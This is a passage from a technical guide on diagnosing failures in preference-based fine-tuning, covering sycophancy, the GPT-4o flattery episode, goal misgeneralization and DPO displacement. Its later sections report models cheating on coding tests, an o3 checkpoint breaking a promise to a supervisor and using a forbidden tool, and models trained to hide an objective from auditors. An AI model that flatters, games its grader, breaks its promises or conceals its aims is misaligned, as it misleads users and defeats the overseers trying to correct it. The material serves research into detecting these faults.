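If the reward model fits the labelers exactly, a small amount of optimization makes the policy agree more when $B$ is positive and less when it is negative. Counting the pairs in which labelers usually prefer the agreeing answer can give the wrong sign. For example, if they prefer it 55% of the time in nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth, the count favors agreement nine to one, but $B$ is −0.11. Under strong optimization, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the average, so a few very appealing falsehoods can reverse the direction of the policy's change.

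Shapira and colleagues took questions that included a mistaken suggestion from the user, generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it for each question, and scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

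The paper attributes sycophancy to people's preferences rather than to a failure of reward modeling. The experiment doesn't establish that, because it measured reward models and collected no human choices. A reward model that learned the wrong feature from good labels would give the same result. To distinguish the two explanations, labelers would have to judge the same agreeing and correcting answers that the reward models scored.

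Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because that person may believe a misconception in the prompt. A company can test this cheaply by having the user and someone else label the same pairs of responses. If they disagree, the company should check who is right before blaming the user, since the user knows what the prompt meant and an outsider may not.

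Sycophancy may have sources other than preference labels. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show that preference labels are the cause. The optimization method also matters. Sharma and colleagues found that repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. It became less common under best-of-$n$ sampling with the same reward model, though from a different starting policy.

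Sycophancy is difficult to measure. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that current studies don't measure whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic, and that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related behaviors. For example, a model that changes its answer after an objection may be giving in, or it may have been unsure to begin with.

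### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a fuller account. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

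Here is how a new reward can do this even if the old one stays the same. Say that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary reward and 1.5 points higher on user feedback. With weight $w$ on the feedback, its total advantage is $1.5w - 1$. Flattery loses as long as $w$ is below two thirds and wins above that. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI published none.)

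Several tests could have caught the problem before the release:

| Test | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good | None of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | It relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt the behavior was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results |

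The user trial is the clearest example of a measure that shares the labelers' error. It counted thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained to get clicks was likely to score well. The testers' judgment was better informed, though it was only an impression, and OpenAI later said that launching was the wrong decision.

Labelers rewarding the wrong thing may well be the main cause of the episode, but the published evidence can't distinguish this from several other causes. Users may have used their clicks to favor flattering responses, the reward model may have exaggerated a slight preference in those clicks, or both effects may have been harmless until OpenAI gave the feedback too much weight. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

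OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial individually. But the release tests didn't measure sycophancy, so any one of the changes could have increased it on its own without being noticed. A proper test would involve retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and scoring every version for sycophancy. People other than the users would also rate the answers that got the most thumbs-up clicks.

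### Error or disagreement

OpenAI also noted in its first account that with 500 million weekly users, no single default can suit everyone. Labelers who disagree aren't necessarily making mistakes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when labels depend on hidden context, which is anything that affects a labeler's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity.

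They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the usual training method ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses. The rule ignores how strongly anyone feels, and it can pick a response that is nobody's favorite. Imagine that half the labelers like to do repairs themselves and the other half don't, and that they would rate four answers to the tap question from 0 to 10 as follows:

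| Answer | People who do repairs | People who don't | Average rating | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full repair instructions | 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| Advice to call a plumber | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Half the instructions, then advice to call a plumber | 4 | 4 | 4 | 67% |
| The same mixture, badly written | 3 | 3 | 3 | 33% |

The reward model will score the mixed answer highest only because everyone prefers it to the badly written version. Neither group would choose it, and its average rating is below that of the first two answers. Every label accurately reports the labeler's preference, and more labels would not change the result. A policy that asked whether the user wanted to do the repair could give each group the answer it rates 10.

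Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tried this on Anthropic's comparisons, where some labelers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The model's input did not include which aim each labeler had followed. The predicted scores spread out where the two aims conflicted. Penalizing that spread made the reward model much less likely to favor responses that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

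A wide spread can come from carelessness as well as real disagreement, because careless choices are hidden context too. To tell them apart, the company can ask the same labelers about the same pairs again a few weeks later. Those who contradict themselves are careless or undecided, while those who repeat their choices but differ from one another really disagree. The company can then tell everyone the relevant fact, such as that removing the handle with the water on can flood the kitchen. If the labelers converge on the safe answer, the earlier disagreement was mostly error, although people can also agree because the explanation was one-sided. If they remain divided, they probably want different things.

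Expert relabeling can't resolve that kind of division. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Each user has judged their own needs correctly, and the average rating goes up. The developers would have to look at low-income students' ratings separately to notice the harm.

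## Failures that remain when the reward is right

The tests so far check the reward for errors, but a policy can also fail when the reward is accurate. The optimizer may not work properly, or the model may be unable to write a good answer. Training may also have taught it a habit that earned reward on the training prompts but fails on others. To check for these causes, the company can repeat the training with a reward it trusts, keeping the starting policy, prompts and settings the same. If the new policy still fails, errors in the original reward can't be the whole explanation.

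### The control run with a trusted reward

Ziegler and colleagues did an early version of this with GPT-2. They trained a classifier to recognize positive Amazon reviews and treated its score as the true reward. They optimized some policies directly on that score and others on reward models trained on simulated choices based on it. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the learned rewards worked nearly as well as the true one.

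The team also estimated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence. They sampled many continuations from the starting model and weighted each by $e^{r/\beta}$, which approximates the exact solution of the training objective. After 2 million training samples, the length of their main runs, the PPO policies were still well below this maximum. Longer training closed most of the gap. A company can make the same estimate for its own runs, but only at small KL divergences, because at larger ones the starting model almost never produces the text that the optimal policy would.

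The control run and the original run should be compared at the same KL divergence. A fixed penalty coefficient $\beta$ doesn't guarantee this, because runs that differed only in their random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% per update to keep the policy near a target divergence.

Plumbers can't score millions of answers, so the company needs prompts whose answers it can check automatically, for example against a plumber's list of required steps. If it suspects a specific loophole, it can remove the loophole instead. The baseline in *Steering RL Training* is this kind of control, a model trained in an environment without the loophole that the other models can exploit.

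The control run is most informative alongside best-of-$n$ sampling from the starting policy, with the trusted score picking the winner.

| Cause | Trusted reward during the control run | Best-of-$n$ with the trusted score | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the original reward | Rises | Finds good responses | Good on training prompts and new ones |
| Faulty optimization | Stalls or falls | Finds good responses | Bad on both |
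| Inability | Stalls | Finds no good responses | Bad on both |
| Misgeneralization | Rises | Finds good responses | Good on training prompts, bad on some new ones |

### Faulty optimization

When the optimizer causes the failure, the proxy reward stalls, or it falls along with an independent score. In Tien and colleagues' running task, for example, the learned reward was correctly higher for a better policy, but training never found that policy.

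The cause can be a programming error. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue stories in a positive tone, a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing natural language while training pushed it toward the lowest-scoring text. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The team was asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

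This kind of bug is easy to mistake for reward hacking because the responses are fluent and consistently bad. In the tap example with $\beta = 0.5$, training on the intended goal with its sign reversed would raise the share of long answers from 10% to 45% instead of cutting it to 1.5%.

The company can find such a bug by scoring saved responses with the reward model outside the training code. These scores rise if the policy is exploiting the reward model and fall if the sign is wrong. The training log may not show this difference if it records the reward after the faulty step.

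Another quick check is to replace the reward with a simple rule, such as how close the response is to 100 words. If the policy can't learn even that, the problem is probably in the optimizer or its settings. Success rules out only gross errors, since length is easy to learn.

### Rewards that barely differ

Training can also stall without any bug if the policy's responses to a prompt all get nearly the same reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with reward variance, the variance of the rewards across responses to the same prompt.

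Suppose the policy writes the long tap answer with probability $p$ and the short one otherwise, and their scores differ by $\Delta$. A language model computes a number called a logit for each option and converts the logits to probabilities. The average reward changes with the long answer's logit at the rate

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta, \qquad \text{and the reward variance is}\quad p(1-p)\,\Delta^2$$

The variance of the reward across the policy's answers and the gradient of the average reward are both close to zero if the scores are nearly equal or the policy almost always writes the same answer, so training gets almost no signal. For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. Reducing the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long.

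The variance has to be measured within each prompt. A reward model might score plumbing answers around 3 and roofing answers around −2, yet give almost the same score to every answer to a prompt about a dripping tap.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model's score as the true reward. They trained proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They also made a compressed version of the true reward that ranks all responses correctly but gives them similar scores. All rewards were on a common scale.

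| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, even the true reward did worse than one of the proxies. With longer training, the proxies' gains leveled off sooner and could reverse because of reward hacking.

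Across the six reward models other than the true reward, the improvement after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation means little, because one of the six was designed to be perfectly accurate but slow. But the experiment shows that a slow control run doesn't rule out the original reward as the cause of the failure. The company should give the control run enough time and start it from the same policy as the original run, because a reward that varies a lot across one policy's responses may hardly vary across another's.

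Best-of-$n$ uses only the ranking of responses, so small score differences don't weaken it. If picking the best of 16 responses with the trusted score gives much better answers but training on that score stalls, the problem is in the optimization. One easy remedy to try is a smaller $\beta$, which gives small score differences more effect.

### When partial credit stalls training

A trusted reward can also stall training by giving too much credit to mediocre answers. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified policy in which each response has its own independent logit. Training then changes the logit of response $y$ at the rate

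$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. A response gains faster if it scores well, but also if it is already common.

Suppose a complete repair answer scores 1, a correct repair without the safety step scores 0.8, and everything else scores −1. The starting policy writes the complete answer 0.1% of the time and the incomplete one 10% of the time. The average reward is −0.82, and the incomplete answer's logit initially grows 89 times as fast as the complete one's. As the policy shifts toward the incomplete answer, the average reward approaches 0.8, and the complete answer's advantage over that average shrinks from 1.8 to 0.2. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay in learning the best answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer starts out rare enough. Scoring the incomplete answer −1 removes the delay but makes the reward less accurate.

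They found a similar effect in a language model with 1.7 billion parameters that had to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that met both led it to learn both. In some other cases, though, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed without it. If the control run stops improving while its answers are still incomplete, the company should try the other scoring rule before concluding that the model can't do better.

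Measuring the reward model's accuracy can't replace these runs. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models against 13 reward models, and also devised accuracy measures that ignore errors unlikely to affect training. These measures usually predicted how much the language models improved better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

### Inability

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy sometimes writes. To test whether the model is capable of a good answer, the company samples many responses to each prompt from the starting policy, and plumbers look for at least one good one. If each response is good with probability $p$, the chance of finding one among $n$ is

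$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of responses are good, 50 samples will include at least one good response about 40% of the time, and 300 samples will 95% of the time. Finding no good response among 300 therefore suggests that good ones make up less than 1% of responses, but not that they never occur. The company should run this search separately for each prompt, because a model that answers questions about taps well may never answer questions about boilers well.

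Training can in principle make a rare good answer common, but the policy has to change a lot. Raising the share of good answers from 0.1% to 50% takes at least 2.8 nats of KL divergence, so a strong KL penalty can prevent it. Training may also take a long time. Even for a reward chosen to make training fast, Razin and colleagues' upper limit on training time is inversely proportional to the good answer's initial probability.

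A model may also have the necessary knowledge but not use it by default. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) provisionally call a model capable of a task if it does the task well after a little tuning, through prompts or a small amount of training data. The company could test for this by adding a reminder about safety to the prompt, or by fine-tuning a copy on a few dozen answers written by plumbers. If the copy then answers other questions well, the model had the ability, and supervised examples are a better remedy than a new reward.

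If the model still fails when the reward is right, it may be too weak or may lack information, as with the truncated passages in Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment. A better reward alone wouldn't fix either problem.

### Misgeneralization

A policy can earn its reward legitimately throughout training and still learn the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game whose only reward is for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The reward was correct in every level, but during training the agent could earn it equally well by seeking the coin or by moving right.

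Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a loss of ability. In one example, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the team flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated well but followed the bot and kept incurring penalties. Only the second case counts as goal misgeneralization, because the agent still had its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

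An average success rate can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the game, found that an agent trained the same way got randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels. But an agent that ignored the coin would run into it by accident in 55.50% of levels. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. That agent also ran past coins without turning toward them.

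*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that misgeneralization can occur when few training situations separate the intended aim from a wrong one. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the two aims lead to different behavior on one prompt in 1,000, a policy with the wrong aim loses at most 0.001 in average reward, so training does little to correct it. The paper's remedy is to train for the situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible result. This made misgeneralization less common but didn't eliminate it.

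The number of separating examples needed depends on the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped a lot. But Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then let the cheese's position vary within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The home-repair model could misgeneralize if all its training prompts were about plumbing. Answers that began by telling the user to shut off the water would have deserved their high scores. If a user then asked how to replace an electrical socket, the model might tell them to shut off the water and never mention the power.

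To check whether the reward is also wrong on such prompts, the company can score this answer and a correct one with the original reward model. If the correct answer scores higher, the policy misgeneralized, and further training on some electrical prompts with the same reward should help. If the wrong answer scores higher, the reward model also fails on the new prompts, and the same training would make the policy worse.

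In Shah and colleagues' example from preference-based fine-tuning, it is unclear whether the reward was right. InstructGPT gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had trained mostly on harmless questions, where being informative was always right. But the contractors had prioritized helpfulness when labeling, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for such answers were noisy, with some labelers favoring them and others not.

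Correct answers can also teach a bad habit through the reasoning that comes with them. Azarbal and colleagues (*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*) asked a model to solve programming problems with a prompt that encouraged it to cheat on the tests. They kept only the solutions that didn't cheat, then fine-tuned models on those solutions and the reasoning behind them, without that prompt. GPT-4o cheated more often afterward. GPT-4.1, which had cheated a lot before fine-tuning, cheated less, but every model they tried cheated more than it did after ordinary training.

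Azarbal checked many of the 146 training examples by hand and removed two or three cheating solutions that the automatic judge had missed. The reasoning is the more likely explanation, since half of the examples mentioned a test and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Training on the answers alone would test this, but the team hadn't done so. Because the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, it shows only that correct outcomes don't guarantee a good policy. It doesn't measure how often preference-based fine-tuning has this effect.

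### Does the policy pursue its grader's approval?

A policy can earn full reward in training by aiming to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, this policy behaves just like one with the intended aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what the model believes about its grader.

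They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one behavior and another authority, such as the users or the developer, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. None of them show an AI model acting on these preferences. The team then gives both copies the same tasks and measures how often each shows the behavior. If $R_1$ is the rate when the grader supposedly prefers it, and $R_2$ the rate when the other authority does, the result is

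$$\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means that the model follows the grader's preference over the opposing authority's. The opposing authority is necessary because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users want the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its task without it. It broke the promise at these rates:

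| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. This may be because later checkpoints learn more readily from documents about any authority's preferences. Tests of coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotes, count against this explanation, because sensitivity to the grader rose during training while the results for pairs of other authorities changed little. The honesty test has no such control, because it compared the grader only with OpenAI's leadership.

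The method also gave sensible results for models whose aims the team knew more about. It mostly identified which authority each of three specially trained models served, although the model trained to please users often appeared to favor the grader. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The shifts were smaller for Kimi K2.5, at 15 points for the version that had learned to cheat and 2 for the original.

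This was capabilities training with automatic graders, not preference-based fine-tuning. The rise over training comes from a single run. Programming tasks often contain visible clues about grading, such as unit tests, but ordinary chat prompts usually don't, so preference-based fine-tuning could have a weaker effect. A company that tries the method and finds no difference can't be sure that the grader has no influence on its model's behavior, because the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough.

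### Can auditors find a hidden aim?

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues studied a case closer to preference-based fine-tuning in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents about biases that reward models supposedly have, and it learned to cater to those biases in its answers. Three of four auditing teams discovered this hidden objective.

That success may not carry over to other models or methods. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a version of the model, built on Llama 3.3, that was also trained never to admit what it was doing. Standard techniques that relied only on talking to it failed. The biases were also fictional, so an outside reader couldn't recognize them from the answers alone.

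Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviors and had an AI agent investigate them, allowing it ten guesses about each model. One of its guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat access, and in 58% with its best tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the audited model to continue. Models trained on documents about their behavior were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. Marks and colleagues' model also learned from documents, so their result may overstate how easily auditors would find an aim that a policy had learned from its rewards.

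Audits through conversation also seem to work better when the model mentions its bias. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the success of such audits correlated at 0.79 with how often the model's written reasoning openly used the planted bias. A policy that follows a bias without mentioning it may therefore pass an audit. Before trusting an audit that finds no bias in its home-repair model, the company could use rewards, not documents, to plant a known bias in a copy and see whether its auditors find it.

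## Diagnosing methods without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so a company that uses it has no reward model to score its checkpoints with. Its home-repair model can still pad answers or leave out safety steps. The policy's own probabilities imply a reward, but that reward behaves differently from a separate model's score, so some of the earlier tests need a substitute.

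### The implicit reward

Solving the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward, and the second is a constant for each prompt that cancels out of the DPO loss. If DPO with $\beta = 0.5$ raises the share of long tap answers from 10% to 50%, the long answer's implicit reward is $0.5 \log 5 = 0.80$ and the short one's is $0.5 \log(0.5/0.9) = -0.29$. The gap of 1.1 matches the proxy reward gap in the original tap example.

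The average implicit reward of the policy's own responses is always $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. In the example, it is 0.26, or half of 0.51 nats. Because it rises whenever the policy moves away from the reference policy, whether the answers get better or worse, a company can't plot it beside a judge's scores as a second measure of quality.

| Earlier test | Version for DPO |
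|---|---|
| Comparison with the reference policy | Unchanged |
| Proxy and judge scores across checkpoints | Plot the judge's score against KL divergence |
| Learning curve | Retrain the policy on parts of the data and count failures |
| Labels on the policy's current responses | Compare them with the implicit reward at a saved checkpoint |
| Pairs that differ in one feature | Score them with a separate reward model trained on the same comparisons, because the implicit reward is sensitive to wording |
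| Relabeling by experts | Unchanged |
| Control run with a trusted reward | Relabel the same pairs with the trusted score and repeat DPO |

### Over-optimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$. IPO and SLiC apply different loss functions to the same log ratios as DPO. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

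As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, much as it does when a policy trains against a reward model. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest hardly did so under IPO. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning results also fit these win rates, but a parabola in the square root of KL fit about equally well, so the match is weak evidence that the two declines have the same mechanism.

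Neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons tracked the win rate among models of the same size. A company therefore can't use these numbers to choose a checkpoint and needs an outside judge.

The decline resembles reward hacking, but it can have a different cause. Under PPO, the policy generates responses during training and can be reinforced for those the reward model overrates. Under ordinary DPO, the policy generates nothing during training, so it can't find such errors by trial. Labels that favor length can still teach it to pad its answers. It can also drift toward responses that no label covers, because the loss barely constrains their probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses and two contradictory labels, one ranking the first response above the second and the other ranking the second above the first. The probabilities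 (0.5, 0.5, 0) minimize the loss, but so do probabilities arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 1), which put nearly all the weight on a response that nobody judged.

### When preferred responses become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how much the preferred response gains in likelihood relative to the rejected one, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

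Suppose labelers prefer a tap answer with a brief instruction to shut off the water over one with a page of warnings. A third kind of answer doesn't mention shutting off the water, and it appears in none of the pairs. Suppose also that training can change only one number, $s$, which controls how cautious the policy is, and that the three answers have logits $s$, $2s$ and $-s$. With $\beta = 0.5$:

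| | Brief instruction (preferred) | Page of warnings (rejected) | No instruction (not in the data) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, $s = 1$ | 26% | 71% | 4% | 0.69 |
| Later, $s = 0$ | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.47 |
| Later still, $s = -1$ | 11% | 4% | 84% | 0.31 |
| A different policy | 71% | 26% | 4% | 0.31 |

Training lowers $s$ because that is the only way to make the brief instruction more likely relative to the page of warnings. The loss falls throughout, yet the model ends up omitting the safety step 84% of the time. The policy in the last row has the same loss and does what the company wanted, but no value of $s$ produces it. The harm arises because the answers share a parameter. If each answer had its own independent logit, a small training step on this pair would always make the preferred answer more likely.

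Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in language models trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. The displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" became more likely.

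They then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses per request. If only one was a refusal, it was labeled as preferred. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for the smaller Gemma model. As in the tap example, training the models to prefer one refusal over another made them refuse less.

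Their explanation is that the two responses in a pair have similar internal representations, so pushing one down also pushes down the other. They measure this with a score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

Here $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the preferred and rejected responses. In tests on subsets of 512 pairs, higher scores went with larger falls in the preferred response's probability, and low-scoring pairs raised it. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores raised refusal rates above their starting level. Less training can't explain an increase, so this is good evidence that the discarded pairs caused the drop in refusal rates when they were included.

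It is less clear how alarming a falling probability is by itself. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reference policy has usually been trained on the preferred responses. If those responses resemble the reference policy's own samples, their average log ratio is roughly minus the KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one, so the average must fall as the trained policy moves away from the reference. In their experiments, win rates improved at first as this average fell. The low-scoring pairs are counterexamples to a stronger conclusion, cited in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), that DPO inevitably makes the preferred response less likely.

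### Reading the logged probabilities

Developers should log how the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses in held-out pairs change relative to the reference policy. They should also sample new responses, because if the logged responses become less likely, the logs can't show which others became more likely.

| Preferred | Rejected | Other evidence | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Judge's score rises | Training is working |
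| Falls | Falls further | Judge's score rises | Ordinary movement away from the reference policy, or harmless displacement |
| Falls | Falls further | Judge's score rises, then falls as KL grows | Over-optimization |
| Falls | Falls further | Samples contain a bad kind of answer that the pairs lack | Harmful displacement |
| Falls | Falls further | The policy's most probable response gains | Squeezing, described below |
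| Stays flat | Falls far | Other tasks get worse | Damage that the preferred response's curve doesn't reveal |

Several rows can apply to one run, since harmful displacement may cause the judge's score to fall. Squeezing occurs when lowering the probability of rejected responses shifts probability toward outputs the model already favored. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports squeezing in a model with 410 million parameters, along with an especially steep drop in the probability of responses that were already unlikely.

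Averages can hide displacement on individual pairs, so it helps to plot a histogram of the log ratios at each checkpoint. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked preferred summaries that had become less likely after one pass through the data. Under DPO, 99.99% of them became even less likely in the second pass, compared with 10.91% under a modified loss.

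Many developers add a supervised term that rewards the policy for reproducing preferred responses. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), this term kept the preferred responses' implicit reward between −0.072 and +0.052, while the rejected responses' reward fell to −14.2. The model still lost ability on tasks outside the preference data. Mathematics and reasoning need particular attention because each problem has only a few correct responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point when reviewing earlier reports of losses in these areas.

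### Weighting old pairs toward the current policy

If DPO over-optimizes because its pairs no longer resemble the policy's responses, it should help to give more weight to pairs the policy might still generate. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) multiply each pair's DPO loss by the same kind of weight that Ackermann and colleagues used to retrain a reward model.

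Their explanation involves the KL penalty, which DPO applies only indirectly. Near the start of training, the loss behaves like a reward term plus a penalty on the squared difference between the two log ratios. When the pairs come from the current policy, this penalty's average gradient is proportional to that of a KL penalty. With old pairs, it mostly limits how the policy changes on responses in the dataset, and it can shift probability toward other responses.

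A model with 3 billion parameters was trained on summaries labeled by a gold reward model. At $\beta = 0.01$, DPO and most of its regularized variants peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then got worse. The weighted version kept improving or leveled off, and settled at about 30 nats. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's answers to those in the dataset 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

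However, the weights also slow training. In the tap example, the pair's weight falls from 1 to 0.61 at $s = 0$ and to 0.03 at $s = -1$, so the policy almost stops learning from it. Nguyen and colleagues saw the average ratio shrink during training and describe the effect as implicit early stopping. The company can separate the two explanations by stopping an ordinary DPO run at the same KL divergence. If the resulting policy is as good as the weighted one, the weighting may have helped only by ending training sooner. Weighting also can't supply a label for an answer that the dataset lacks.

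### Replacing the pairs with fresh ones

Fresh pairs can supply those labels. The company restarts from the reference policy and trains in rounds, sampling each round's pairs from the current policy. To isolate the effect of freshness, it keeps the prompts, labelers and total number of pairs the same as in the original run. In the tap example, answers without the safety step would soon appear in the pairs, and labelers could reject them.

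*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this should work. Each sufficiently large batch moves the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch contains more of the responses the best policy would give. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for the fresh-pair method and, in the worst case, to $1/\varepsilon^2$ for any method limited to the initial policy's pairs. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these factors are 2.3 and 100, before constants. The proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy can represent the best solution. In the paper's language-model experiments, DPO with fresh pairs also beat DPO with a fixed dataset.

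One round of self-generated pairs isn't enough for this test. The refusal experiment used the starting models' own responses and still made the models less safe, while DPO on preferences between other models' responses did not. No one collected a second round after the refusal rate began to drop, so the experiment doesn't show whether continued sampling would have corrected the drop.

### A matched explicit reward model

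The company can also train an explicit reward model on the same pairs, from the same starting model and with the same loss. This model differs only in computing its score from the hidden representation of the whole response instead of from word probabilities.

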